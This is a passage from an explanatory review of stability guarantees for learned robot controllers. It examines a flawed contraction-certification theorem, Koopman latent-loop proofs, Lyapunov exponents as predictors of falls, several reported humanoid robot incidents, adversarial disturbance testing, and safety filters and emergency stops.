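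It is unclear whether the loss trains the policy or only the metric. Zinage and colleagues write the loss as a function of the metric network's weights alone. If it trains only those weights, the policy would learn exactly as it does under PPO, and the metric would merely describe the result. But calculating $\dot V$ involves the policy's response to its sensors, so the loss could also change the policy, and a diagram of the method mentions "PPO & Contraction Rewards". They add that the metric can share layers with the policy, in which case the loss could also change the policy through those layers.

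One of their comparisons suggests that the choice of metric affects the policy. When they replaced the learned metric with a fixed one based on ordinary distance, the failure rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. If the metric only described the policy, replacing it could not have changed the failure rate. The failures may have occurred because, as in the one-dimensional example, the fixed metric requires ordinary distances to shrink at every moment, even where a stable robot cannot achieve this.

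### Handstands on a moving platform

In the hardware task, the Go1 robot did a handstand on a moving platform, starting at the centre of a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres. It stayed inside the circle under ContractionPPO but drifted out under plain PPO and TumblerNet, another learned controller. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which adjusts to changing conditions, did better than these two but also eventually failed.

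Zinage and colleagues then repeated the handstand in a wind tunnel at 4.8, 6.4, 8.0 and 9.6 metres per second. The top speed is a fresh breeze, and the robot's training had included no wind. Stronger wind pushed the robot farther from its starting position, but it stayed within the circle at all four speeds. They tested only ContractionPPO in the wind, so these trials do not show whether the other controllers would have failed. They also do not say how many times they repeated each trial.

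The failure rates come from a much larger test, and the paper reports them inconsistently:

| Method | Failures in the table (%) | Failures in the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0 | 10 |
| RMA | 20 | 38 |
| Plain PPO | 99 | 89 |
| TumblerNet | 100 | 100 |

The table covers 2,500 episodes for each method, 500 at each of five settings for the platform's movement. It shows no failures for ContractionPPO, while the figure in the text would mean 250. The text also mentions a gradual increase in failures as the platform's movements become more complex, whereas the table has zero at every setting. The *ContractionPPO* project page repeats the table's figures without the conflicting text.

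The paper does not state where these episodes took place, but they were almost certainly simulated. Otherwise, the table and the fixed-ruler comparison would represent 12,500 handstands on a real robot, most of which failed. The results for the physical Go1 are therefore a small number of successful demonstrations, and the percentages should not be read as its failure rates.

Both kinds of evidence suggest that ContractionPPO is better than plain PPO at this task, but they do not show whether the contraction loss is the reason. The method also limits the policy's Lipschitz constant by rescaling its weights, much as Shin and colleagues did for the humanoid TOCABI, and it was not compared with a policy that had this limit but no contraction loss.

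### A sign error in the guarantee

The theorem behind the word "certified" does not hold. Contraction requires

$$A^\top M + MA + \dot M + \alpha M \preceq 0$$

where $A$ contains the slopes of the closed loop and the symbol $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. This matrix is the residual. The theorem rescales it by the metric, which turns the last term into $+\alpha$, and bounds its largest eigenvalue. Let $N$ be the sum of the theorem's bounds on the other terms, which depend on the physics, the policy and the metric. The printed result is

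$$\text{largest eigenvalue} \le N - \alpha$$

and the paper concludes that the robot is stable whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $N$. But $\alpha$ is a number the designer chooses. A large enough choice would certify any system with finite bounds.

In the system $\dot x = x$, every deviation grows exponentially. With $M = 1$, the bound $N$ is 2. Choosing $\alpha = 3$ makes the printed bound $2 - 3 = -1$, which wrongly certifies the system as stable. The true residual is $2 + 3 = 5$.

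The last step of the proof mistakenly changes a term from $+\alpha$ to $-\alpha$. The corrected bound is $N + \alpha$. Every part of $N$ is a size and cannot be negative, so the corrected bound is always positive and can never certify anything. For the stable system $\dot x = -x$, the true residual is $-2 + \alpha$, which is negative for any $\alpha$ below 2. The corrected bound is $2 + \alpha$, because taking sizes discards the minus sign that makes the system stable.

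The wrong sign appears in both an earlier draft and the later version of the paper. The project page has a better description of the result, as a bound on the residual rather than on the rate, but no corrected theorem. The theorem also contradicts the paper's account of training, where a larger $\alpha$ correctly makes the contraction condition harder to satisfy.

A repaired theorem would need to track signs, as Harapanahalli and colleagues' method does. Another approach would extend the condition from sampled states to nearby ones. If the residual is at most −0.1 at a sample and changes by no more than 10 per unit of distance, it stays negative within 0.01 of that sample. But the state in ContractionPPO has about 30 variables, and covering a one-unit range in each would take more than $10^{50}$ samples. The contraction loss therefore remains a penalty, and its results on the platform are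 experimental evidence.

### Proofs about the wrong loop

A sound proof can also be misleading if it is about a learned model of the robot rather than the robot itself. Koopman controllers translate the robot's state into a longer list of numbers, the latent state, chosen so that a linear rule approximately predicts how it changes. The linear rule makes stability easy to check, because the controlled latent system is stable if all the eigenvalues of its matrix have magnitude less than 1.

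Abduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, point out that the proof covers a latent loop in which the model receives its own last prediction, whereas on the robot, physics produces the next state and the controller translates it into the latent space at every step. They trained 40 standard Koopman controllers to balance four simulated systems, including a pendulum with two links and a cart with two linked poles. All 40 were stable in the latent model but unstable on the simulated system. In one run, the model predicted recovery from a tilt of 0.6 degrees, but the poles fell over.

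A model can predict accurately and still produce an unstable controller. On a cart with a single pole, two kinds of model had almost the same prediction error over 14 steps, 0.013 and 0.012. None of the ten controllers based on the first kind was stable, but all ten based on the second were.

Two methods that force the learned model to be stable by construction produced 80 models in total, and none gave a stable controller. Abuduweili and Liu prove that a model which is stable without control cannot match the slopes of a system which is unstable without control. For example, suppose a robot's deviation follows $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$, but the model has to be stable without control and learns 0.9 instead of 1.2. The feedback $u_t = -0.1x_t$ then multiplies the deviation by 0.8 at each step in the model, so it shrinks, but by 1.1 on the robot, so it grows.

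Their remedy, Tangent-Invariant Koopman (TIK), estimates those slopes from recorded data near the target and builds them into the latent model. All 40 TIK controllers were stable on the simulated systems. Close to the target, TIK applies the same feedback as a classical linear controller designed from the estimated slopes, so the neural network contributes little to stability there. The network is useful for predicting larger movements, such as swinging a pole up.

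Abduweili and Liu also designed a test to confirm stability from recorded data alone. It needs upper limits on the measurement noise and on how sharply the system's dynamics curve. All 20 TIK controllers passed in six of seven data conditions. In the seventh, which had more noise, none passed although all were stable, so a failed test means only that stability is unproven. A pass is not conclusive either, because the estimated limit on curvature was high enough in only 80 of 100 cases, so they call their results empirical checks and not formal certificates.

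Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, found a related fault in a learned model of a simulated flexible arm. The arm has 40 state variables but can topple in only one way. The model was trained only to predict its own latent states and left out this unstable motion, so its controller let the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. A second model, also trained to reconstruct the arm's full state over many steps, kept the motion, and its controller brought the arm upright. Their proof that this method works covers linear systems, so it does not apply to the arm, which is nonlinear.

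### Contact, sensing and leaving the region

ContractionPPO's theory assumes that the robot's physics is smooth, with a well-defined slope in every state. Foot contact breaks this assumption, because a foot changes speed almost instantly when it strikes the floor. A simulator can soften the impact, which makes the slopes finite but still very steep, and any bound that depends on the steepest slope becomes too loose to use. Holding a handstand may involve fewer impacts than walking, so success at it is limited evidence about walking. Abduweili and Liu likewise leave contact and hardware noise to future work.

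Most of these proofs also assume that the controller knows the full state. Lutkus and colleagues say they assume this to keep the problem manageable. A real Go1 has to estimate its velocity, so a proof about the complete loop would have to include the estimator and its errors, as well as the motors and communication delays. Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) note in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* that proofs for learned motion plans typically assume a "perfect executor", a lower-level controller that follows the plan exactly. Harapanahalli and colleagues' quadrotor certificate sets no limit on the commands, although real motors have limits.

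Finally, a certificate applies only while the robot stays in the region it covers. A Lyapunov level set keeps the robot inside, as in the one-dimensional example, but a contraction region may not. Some of Harapanahalli and colleagues' simulated drones left the verified region and came back, and the proof did not apply while they were outside. ContractionPPO's theorem, even if it were correct, would cover only the states explored in training. A hard shove from a person is likely to push a robot out of that set, so the guarantee would no longer apply when people nearby most need it.

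## Whether divergence predicts falls and accidents in the field

Lowering a robot's Lyapunov exponent makes people safer only if the exponent is related to accidents. Researchers have tested that relationship longest in human walking. About a third of adults over 65 fall at least once a year, according to *The validation of new phase-dependent gait stability measures* (Jin, Kistemaker and colleagues, 2021). Gait researchers have tried to identify the people who fall by estimating exponents from recordings of their walking.

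### Two exponents from one walk

Nobody can start a person's walk twice from almost the same state, as Young and Pugeault did with the simulated Walker. Gait researchers instead search one recording for moments that happen to be alike. Bruijn, Meijer and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the stability of human locomotion*, describe the usual method:

1. Record a movement, often that of the trunk, over many strides.
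2. Build a substitute for the full state by combining each reading with slightly delayed ones. *Detecting artificially impaired balance in human locomotion*, for example, takes the velocity of a marker at the base of the neck in three dimensions and adds four delayed copies, which gives 15 numbers for each moment.
3. For each moment, find the most similar moment elsewhere in the recording, and follow the distance between the two from then on.
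4. Average the logarithm of this distance over all the pairs and plot it against time.

The short-term exponent is the slope over the first stride, or half stride, and the long-term exponent is the slope between the fourth and tenth strides. Bruijn and colleagues plot an example in which the short-term slope is 2.2 and the long-term slope is 0.07.

The short-term and long-term exponents can disagree because they describe different stages of the separation. By the fourth stride, the paired moments are nearly as far apart as they can get, so the long-term slope is close to zero however fast they separated. Bruijn and colleagues consider it unclear what this slope represents, and accept only the short-term exponent as an estimate of the maximal Lyapunov exponent.

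Even the short-term exponent can mislead when the motion contains noise. Suppose that a person's deviation from their normal stride follows

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k$$

where $k$ counts strides and $w_k$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The loop halves every deviation, so its true exponent is $\ln 0.5$, about −0.69 per stride. Take two strides whose deviations differ by 0.1. Each then receives its own noise, and one stride later the typical difference is 1.4. The short-term exponent is therefore about 2.6. From the fourth stride to the tenth, the typical difference stays at about 1.63, so the long-term exponent is almost zero. One convergent walk has produced a negative, a positive and a zero exponent.

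A longer recording contains closer matches between strides, which raises the short-term exponent even when the walk is the same. In the example, the exponent rises to 3.3 if the deviations of the paired strides differ by 0.05 instead of 0.1. Bruijn and colleagues report this effect in real recordings and in a simulated walker with noise, so they insist on using the same number of strides for every person.

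A positive short-term exponent is therefore weak evidence of chaos in a person or a physical robot. Young and Pugeault avoided this problem because their simulator had no noise. Applied to the logs of a real robot, the gait method could give a positive exponent even when the loop converges.

Comparing the motion only once per stride gives another answer. The maximum Floquet multiplier is the largest factor by which a small deviation from a repeating gait is multiplied from one stride to the next. The gait is stable if this multiplier is below 1, and in the example it is 0.5. *Lower Local Dynamic Stability and Invariable Orbital Stability* found the same kind of disagreement in patterns of muscle activation. As people walked faster, the short-term exponent indicated less stability, but stability from stride to stride did not change.

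### Simulated walkers that fall

Researchers can count falls directly in a simulated walker. Bruijn and colleagues review a series of such studies, beginning with Su and Dingwell, who added noise to a simple unpowered walker. More noise raised the short-term exponent but not the long-term one. It also caused more falls, because the walker's basin of attraction stayed the same. Roos and Dingwell later found that the short-term exponent predicted the share of trials that ended in a fall in a three-dimensional model. Both studies varied the disturbance and kept the walker the same, so they are less useful to a robot designer who has to choose between two policies for the same floor.

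Bruijn, Bregman and colleagues (2012), in *Maximum Lyapunov exponents as predictors of global gait stability*, varied a walking machine's foot radius, the stiffness of a spring at its hip and the slope it walked down. The short-term exponent predicted the machine's resistance to falling "fairly well", while the long-term exponent was linked to falling only weakly or in the wrong direction. The logarithm of the distance between paired moments after 50 samples, a simpler measure, did better than either exponent. It measures how far apart the runs get rather than how fast they separate from an arbitrary starting distance, so starting the pairs closer together does not inflate it.

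Jin and colleagues tested many more machines and got a less encouraging result. They distinguish stability, which is whether a walker returns to its gait after an infinitely small disturbance, from robustness, which is the largest disturbance it can survive. They searched 2,800 combinations of slope and foot mass for a two-legged walker with pointed feet, and 728 combinations of slope and foot radius for one with round feet, and kept only the stable gaits. For each gait, they raised or lowered the floor at a single step by increasing amounts until the walker could no longer complete 30 steps.

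The short-term exponent did not correlate well with robustness in the round-footed walker. In the pointed-foot walker, two of the measures that Jin and colleagues devised did better. The only measure that was consistent across both machines was the factor by which a foot strike expands or shrinks a small volume of differences between runs. In the round-footed walker, its rank correlation with robustness was −0.80 for steps in the floor and −0.69 for pushes, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. Jin and colleagues had hoped for a correlation stronger than ±0.9 before recommending a measure for people.

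They also rewrote the equations of the pointed-foot walker in terms of momentum instead of velocity. The machine and its falls stayed the same, but most of the new measures changed, and so did their correlations with robustness. An engineer who compares policies by their stretching over short intervals therefore has to settle on one set of variables first.

Williams and Martin (2023), in *Predicting fall risk using multiple mechanics-based metrics for a planar biped model*, simulated a more human-like biped with knees, ankles and a controller. They pushed it slightly at every step and calculated the average number of steps before it failed, which ranged from about 4 to $10^{16}$. Of the 49 metrics they tested, 24 were short-term or long-term exponents of individual joints and positions. No single metric could accurately predict the number of steps. A model that combined the non-exponent metrics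 was substantially more accurate.

This result does not settle whether exponents are useful, because Williams and Martin had trouble calculating them. They represented each gait as a finite set of possible steps, and only 1 per cent of the short-term exponents from this representation matched those from direct simulation. But better calculation would not remove another limitation, which is that the exponent of the undisturbed gait is the same whenever the pushes come. In their tests, one gait lasted about 68,000 steps when the pushes came as the second foot landed, but fewer than 4 when pushes of the same typical size came as the robot began to stand on one leg.

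### People who fall

Experiments on people mostly support the short-term exponent. Bruijn and colleagues cite two studies in which weak electrical stimulation of the organs of balance raised the short-term exponent and left the long-term one unchanged. In another study, larger disturbances raised the short-term exponent more. But the 2018 review *Quantifying Dynamic Balance in Young, Elderly and Parkinson's Individuals* describes the results for disturbed walking as conflicting. In one experiment, shaking the floor made people less stable by this measure, but shaking it harder did not reduce their stability further. Bruijn and colleagues count an experiment on an unstable surface as evidence for the short-term exponent, but the later review lists the same experiment as finding no difference between surfaces.

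The evidence from actual falls is smaller. Bruijn and colleagues describe three main studies:

- Lockhart and Liu found higher short-term exponents in older people who could not avoid falling when they slipped. These people also walked at a different speed from the comparison group, which can change the exponent by itself.
- Among 14 patients with arthritis of the knee, the exponent of the knee's motion had no relationship with the number of falls in the previous year.
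- Among 134 older people, a high short-term exponent of the trunk, combined with more variable movement, distinguished those who had fallen in the previous year from those who had not.

The studies of 14 and 134 people looked at past falls, so a fall may have changed how someone walked rather than resulted from it. The larger study also combined the exponent with variability, which makes it hard to say how much the exponent contributed. Jin and colleagues put the accuracy of such predictions at 80 per cent at best.

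The usefulness of a test for predicting falls depends on how common falls are. Of 300 people over 65, about 100 will fall within a year. If a test correctly classifies 80 per cent of those who fall and 80 per cent of those who don't, it identifies 80 of the fallers and wrongly flags 40 other people. A doctor could use that to decide who should have balance training. Suppose instead that a robot falls in one run out of 1,000 and an equally accurate test examines the start of each run. In 10,000 runs, it would catch 8 of the 10 falls but raise 1,998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 250 would precede a fall.

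Bruijn and colleagues explain why no measure of undisturbed walking can be enough to predict falls. To avoid falling, a walker must cancel the small disturbances of every stride and recover from large ones, and the largest disturbance it can survive must exceed any it meets. These abilities are partly independent. Someone too weak to recover from a stumble may carefully cancel small deviations and so appear very stable. A learned policy could show the same pattern, because a divergence penalty trains it to cancel small deviations but not to recover from a shove. The disturbances a robot meets also depend on where it is used, which an exponent measured in the laboratory cannot reflect.

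A chaotic gait does not imply frequent falls in people either. Bruijn and colleagues note that human gait appears to be chaotic, yet healthy adults walk for years with few falls.

### A measure built around falling

Robot designers have a measure that starts from the failure they want to prevent. Hobbelen and Wisse (2007), in *A Disturbance Rejection Measure for Limit Cycle Walkers*, introduced the gait sensitivity norm for two-legged robots with a repeating gait. The designer chooses a realistic disturbance, such as a small step down, and one or more gait indicators, which are quantities closely connected with falling. The norm is then

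$$\frac{1}{|e_0|}\sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(y_k(i) - y^*(i)\right)^2}$$

where $e_0$ is the size of the disturbance, $y_k(i)$ is the value of indicator $i$ at step $k$ after it, and $y^*(i)$ is the indicator's usual value. A lower norm means that the robot reacts less, or recovers sooner, or both.

Suppose two robots step down by one centimetre, and the indicator is the duration of each step. In the first robot, the duration changes by 0.04 seconds and this error then halves at every step, which gives a norm of 0.046 seconds per centimetre. In the second, the duration changes by only 0.01 seconds and the error shrinks by 20 per cent per step, which gives a norm of 0.017. The first robot converges much faster and would have the lower exponent, but the second robot's norm is almost three times better because its step duration changes much less initially.

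Hobbelen and Wisse varied the floor slope, foot radius and hip spring of a simulated walker, and compared the gait sensitivity norm with the disturbances the walker could survive. The correlation was 93 per cent on average. They also tried the norm on a real two-legged robot. Bruijn and colleagues report that step timing was the only indicator that gave a good prediction in the simulated walker.

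Hobbelen and Wisse also explained why the maximum Floquet multiplier predicts falls poorly. It describes the deviation that dies out most slowly, which need not be the one that makes the robot fall. The maximal Lyapunov exponent has the same weakness. In a humanoid, the fastest-growing difference may be in the swing of an arm, while the body's tilt stays under control.

Researchers have already used the norm in design. *Swing-Leg Retraction for Limit Cycle Walkers Improves Disturbance Rejection* used it to study robots that pull the swinging leg slightly backwards just before the foot lands. In two simulations and a physical prototype, the robot recovered from a disturbance in the fewest steps when the backward movement was mild.

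Engineers could measure the norm on a robot with a learned policy by applying a known disturbance and timing the following steps, without knowing what is inside the network. However, the norm is based on the assumption that the response is proportional to the disturbance, which fails near the edge of the basin of attraction. It was also designed to predict falls. For a robot that might strike someone, a better indicator would be how far its hands and feet stray from their usual paths.

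### Four incidents with humanoids

In May 2025 a Unitree H1 thrashed its limbs while suspended off the ground. Lost ground contact is a plausible cause, though it is unclear whether a learned policy was controlling the robot. A walking policy corrects the body's tilt by pushing with the feet, which does almost nothing in mid-air. Such a policy might respond to a steady tilt of 0.1 by adding 0.02 to its previous command at every step. On the ground, the tilt would shrink and the additions would stop, but in the air they would continue until the command reached a motor limit of 1 after 50 steps, or one second at 50 steps a second. Two robots that began this way from slightly different states would both end up pushing at full strength, so the motion would be violent but not chaotic.

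The case reported in June 2026 is easier to explain. At an amusement park in Xinjiang, north-west China, a kindergarten boy leaned in close to a humanoid performing martial arts, and a spinning kick hit him in the stomach. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, a report for *The Asia Business Daily*, says the boy was reportedly not seriously injured. Chinese media identified the robot as a Unitree G1. Lim puts the force of its kick at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram object, and cites experts who warn that this could damage a small child's internal organs. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended".

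If the engineers are right, the kick was planned and the danger came from the boy's position. In that case, greater stability would not have helped him, because it would have made the robot perform the kick more reliably. A programmed routine may still involve a learned policy, since a network can learn to keep the robot balanced while it follows a fixed sequence of movements. Lim also reports that in March a G1's swinging arm injured a child during a dance at a festival in Shanxi Province.

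*Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) reports that a Unitree H1 veered off course and crashed while sprinting during preparations in Beijing in August 2026. *Humanoid robot loses control during the race* (Williams, 2026) describes a video in which the robot picks up too much speed, cannot stop or turn, hits a protective barrier and falls backwards. The footage does not establish why the robot crashed or whether a learned policy was controlling it.

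The robot was still on its feet when it reached the barrier, which suggests that steering and braking failed before balance did. Steering errors can take a robot off a track without growing exponentially. At 10 metres per second, a robot that points 2 degrees away from its lane drifts sideways by 1.7 metres in five seconds. The drift grows in proportion to time, and the robot will hit the barrier unless something corrects its heading. A lost radio link, a wrong speed command or a fault in the vision system could have the same result.

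During a routine test in Shaoxing, in eastern China, on 7 September 2026, a humanoid suddenly kicked a remote control out of its operator's hand. The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a miscalibrated motion sensor, according to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and says that it was meant to mimic human movements. Another possibility, then, is that the kick was a copied movement that the robot performed at the wrong time. It is again unclear whether a learned policy was running.

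A miscalibrated sensor, one of the developers' two explanations, shifts the motion without making it unpredictable. Suppose a robot's deviation from balance follows $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$, with $u_t = -0.7x_t$, so that the deviation halves at each step. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the action becomes $-0.7(x_t + 0.1)$, and the robot settles at −0.14 instead of zero. The other explanation, a feedback fault, could mean a broken cable, an extra delay or a gain too high for the loop to be stable. The last two could in principle produce chaos.

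### Strange movements and missing denominators

Odd or violent movement is a poor guide to chaos. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre final with its hands in front of its face. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), its developers explained that they had intended a human-style arm swing, and confirmed that the robot learned this gait from rewards in simulation. Swinging the arms fast overheats the shoulder joints, and holding them high let the robot finish the distance.

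Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) report in *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* that another Tien Kung robot tripped over a rival lying on the track, regained its posture within seconds and finished in 38.15 seconds. This shows that the robot could survive at least one large disturbance, but we can't infer the sign of its Lyapunov exponent from the recovery, because a chaotic gait can have a wide basin of attraction.

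Videos also can't show how often robots fail. Sun and colleagues report that 2,056 robots took part in the games. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) reports that the mishaps drew worldwide attention. Robots that walk without trouble rarely do. Four incidents that became news can illustrate what may go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate an accident rate or to compare chaotic policies with convergent ones.

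### How to show that chaos caused an accident

Chaos causes an accident when the robot's ordinary motion magnifies a difference too small to notice, and the magnified difference takes it into a harmful state. To establish this, investigators would need a log of the robot's states, sensor readings and commands at every control step. They would also need the exact policy that was running, including its weights, any filters and the contents of its memory. With these, they could reconstruct the event in a simulator:

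1. Start from a logged state shortly before the accident and check that the simulation reproduces it.
2. Start many more runs from states that differ from the logged one by no more than the sensor error.
3. Measure whether the runs separate exponentially while they are still close, and count how many end in harm.
4. Repeat this from several earlier moments, and again with each suspected fault corrected.

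The replay in the first step has to start no more than one prediction horizon before the accident. If the horizon is 58 steps, as for the chaotic Walker, a replay that starts 30 steps before the accident should match the log, but one that starts 200 steps before it will not, even if the simulator is perfect. Errors in the simulated physics make the match fail sooner. Investigators who start the replay too early could wrongly conclude that their simulator is useless or that the robot had a fault.

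Suppose 1,000 runs start two seconds before a kick, with only tiny differences between them. If 990 of them contain the kick, a tiny difference did not decide the outcome, and something else caused the kick. If only 30 do, and the runs separated exponentially while they were close, chaos is a good explanation of why the kick happened that time, but not of why the policy could produce such a kick at all.

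| Possible cause | What the replays should show | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Runs separate exponentially from most starting moments, and only some end in harm | The separation persists with accurate sensor readings |
| Edge of a basin of attraction | Runs separate only near one particular moment, then settle into different outcomes | A push or stumble at that moment |
| Miscalibrated sensor | Harm in nearly all runs with the faulty reading and few with the corrected one | Disagreement between sensors |
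| Lost ground contact | Similar violent motion in all runs until the feet touch the floor | No force on the feet |
| Operator error | Harm in nearly all runs that include the command | A wrong command or mode in the log |
| Intended motion | The same movement in all runs | The movement in the robot's programme |

More than one row may apply. For example, a miscalibrated sensor could push a robot from a stable gait into a chaotic one. Replays would then diverge only if they included the fault, so the fourth step combines nearby starts with corrected faults.

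None of the reported explanations for the four incidents is based on a test like this. The kick in Xinjiang has a good explanation that does not involve chaos. Chaos could have caused the other three, but so could simpler problems, two of which the developers in Shaoxing named. These incidents are therefore not sound evidence that chaotic policies injure people, or that stability regularisation would have prevented the incidents.

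A study of many robots could answer the general question better than any single investigation. Researchers could estimate each policy's exponent, gait sensitivity norm and recovery from large pushes before deployment, then record falls, collisions and emergency stops per hour of work. If robots with convergent policies fall once in 100 hours and those with chaotic policies fall twice, each group would need to work for about 2,400 hours to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 50 robots per group, this would take 48 hours of operation each. Injuries are much rarer than falls, so comparing injury rates would take far longer.

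## Hazards and safeguards when chaos persists

Engineers have to protect people from a robot long before it has run for enough hours to show whether its Lyapunov exponent matters for safety. In Young and Pugeault's experiments, every walking policy still had a positive exponent after stability training. Safeguards therefore have to work without a long forecast of the robot's motion.

### Hazards outside the reach of a penalty

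A hard shove can still knock a robot out of its basin of attraction, because a divergence penalty trains the policy to cancel only tiny differences.

A machine with stable dynamics can still fail to detect a person. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift truck with an AI system that detects people and applies the brakes. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the system fails to recognise them and the truck does not brake. Even if two almost identical runs of this truck stayed close together, both would hit the person.

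A wrong goal has a similar effect. If a robot has to put a box on a shelf where someone is resting a hand, a more stable policy will bring the box down on the hand more reliably.

People also move, so a posture that was safe a second ago may not be safe now. The simulated walkers trained alone, and their penalties contained no term for distance to a person. GIFT rewards a robot for staying on its reference trajectory, so it could discourage the robot from stepping aside.

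### Deliberately chosen disturbances

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network, the adversary, to make a four-legged robot fall. They limited it to small disturbances of kinds the robot might meet in ordinary use, such as pushes and sensor errors.

The first experiment used a simple walking controller in simulation. Four standard tests with random pushes produced no failure in 1,000 trials, but the adversary toppled the robot every time without using more force. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also tried to topple it, for five minutes each, and only three succeeded.

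The adversary also defeated a much stronger controller, which had helped a team win an underground robotics competition and rarely failed in the field. The real robot lost its balance on flat ground, as the simulated one had, with sensor errors about as large as those that sometimes occur in its orientation estimate.

Shi and colleagues did not measure exponents, so it is unknown whether either controller was chaotic. Chaos isn't necessary for this kind of failure. Suppose a robot's deviation from its gait follows

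$$x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t$$

where each disturbance $w_t$ is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the robot falls if the deviation exceeds 0.45. The loop converges, with an exponent of about −0.11. If the signs are random, the typical deviation is about 0.11 and the robot hardly ever falls. If every disturbance has the same sign, it falls after 22 steps.

Training on the discovered failures helped. Shi and colleagues retrained the stronger controller while the adversary disturbed 5 per cent of the simulated robots. A new adversary then failed to topple it, even with larger sensor errors, and the robot followed commands about as accurately as before. However, the retraining may protect only against the kinds of failure that the search covered. When they retrained the simple controller against pushes from one side, a new adversary succeeded by pushing from the other.

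These results concern the worst case and do not show how often accidents happen. Natural disturbances would rarely match a sequence that an adversary has optimised. The results matter most where somebody might interfere with a robot on purpose, and as a warning that random tests can miss such sequences.

### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. One common design uses a barrier function, a number that is positive in the safe set and zero at its edge. Let the barrier be the distance $d$ between the robot and the nearest person, and let the filter enforce

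$$d_{t+1} \ge 0.95\,d_t$$

At each 0.02-second step, the policy proposes an action and the filter calculates the resulting distance. If the distance would shrink by more than 5 per cent, the filter substitutes the nearest action that complies. The robot may therefore close up to 5 centimetres per step (2.5 metres per second) at a distance of 1 metre, but only 1 centimetre per step (0.5 metres per second) at 0.2 metres.

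At least 95 per cent of the distance remains after each step, so it never reaches zero. This holds whether the policy is chaotic or stable, because the argument does not depend on the policy's future path. The filter predicts only one step ahead, and at an exponent of 0.16 a small error grows by 17 per cent in that step.

The robot can still get uncomfortably close. If it starts 1 metre from the person, it could be 8 centimetres away after one second. Designers can prevent this by measuring $d$ from a boundary around the person, for example half a metre from their body, instead of from the body itself.

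The guarantee also depends on a correct distance. The table shows what happens if the sensor places the person 0.3 metres too far away.

| True distance (m) | Speed limit with a correct reading (m/s) | Speed limit with the faulty reading (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

With the faulty reading, the robot can hit the person at 0.75 metres per second without breaking the filter's rule. If the sensor misses the person altogether, as in the forklift example, the filter does not limit the impact speed.

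The limit applies to how fast the gap closes, so the person's own movement counts too. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second reaches the limit by themselves at 0.6 metres. If they keep coming at that speed, the robot has to back away, which it can't do if it is standing against a wall.

The robot must also be able to brake hard enough to stay within the limit. From 1 metre away, that requires braking at 6.25 metres per second squared, nearly two-thirds of the acceleration of gravity. A robot that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared would still be moving at 1.5 metres per second when it reached a person 1 metre away. Its designers would have to reduce the allowance to about 2.8 per cent per step and cap its speed at 1.4 metres per second.

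A falling humanoid cannot slow down on command, because gravity moves its body and the motors can do little about it once the feet have lost their grip or the body has tipped too far. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If such a robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6.9 metres per second.

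The filter therefore has to protect balance as well as distance. According to Prather and Keller, some controllers already check during each leg swing that the robot can place its foot where it would stop a fall. A footstep lasts roughly half a second, or 25 control steps at 50 per second, well within the chaotic Walker's horizon of 58 control steps. Prather and Keller caution that the check gives only a minimum condition and does not measure how stable the robot is.

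### When cutting the power causes a fall

Cutting power to an arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safe, because brakes lock the joints and hold the arm in place. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid is not necessarily safe when it is powered off with every joint braked. Engineers have to assume that the locked pose is unstable.

A locked robot behaves like a statue. It stays up only if its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover, and in mid-stride it often isn't. Its momentum matters as well. In a simplified model of walking, a robot can come to rest over a point called the capture point:

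$$x_c = x + v\sqrt{h/g}$$

Here $x$ is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, $v$ its speed, $h$ its height and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. With the centre of mass 0.9 metres up and moving at 1 metre per second, the capture point is 30 centimetres ahead of it. If that is beyond the toes of the standing foot, the robot has to take another step to avoid falling, which requires power.

Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that in this kind of stop, the motors keep their power while the machine slows down and lose it afterwards. Digit's motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

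Unlike a power cut, this kind of stop needs working sensors, motors and balance control, so it may fail if a fault in one of these caused the emergency. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the stop a separate, simpler controller and cutting the power only if that controller also fails, accepting a fall as the lesser harm.

Stopping can also create hazards. Many safety standards contain the phrase "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop", but Prather and Keller note that a moving humanoid may have to recoil or shift parts of its body to reach a stable state. A bystander could be in the way of those movements.

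### Protective postures and force limits

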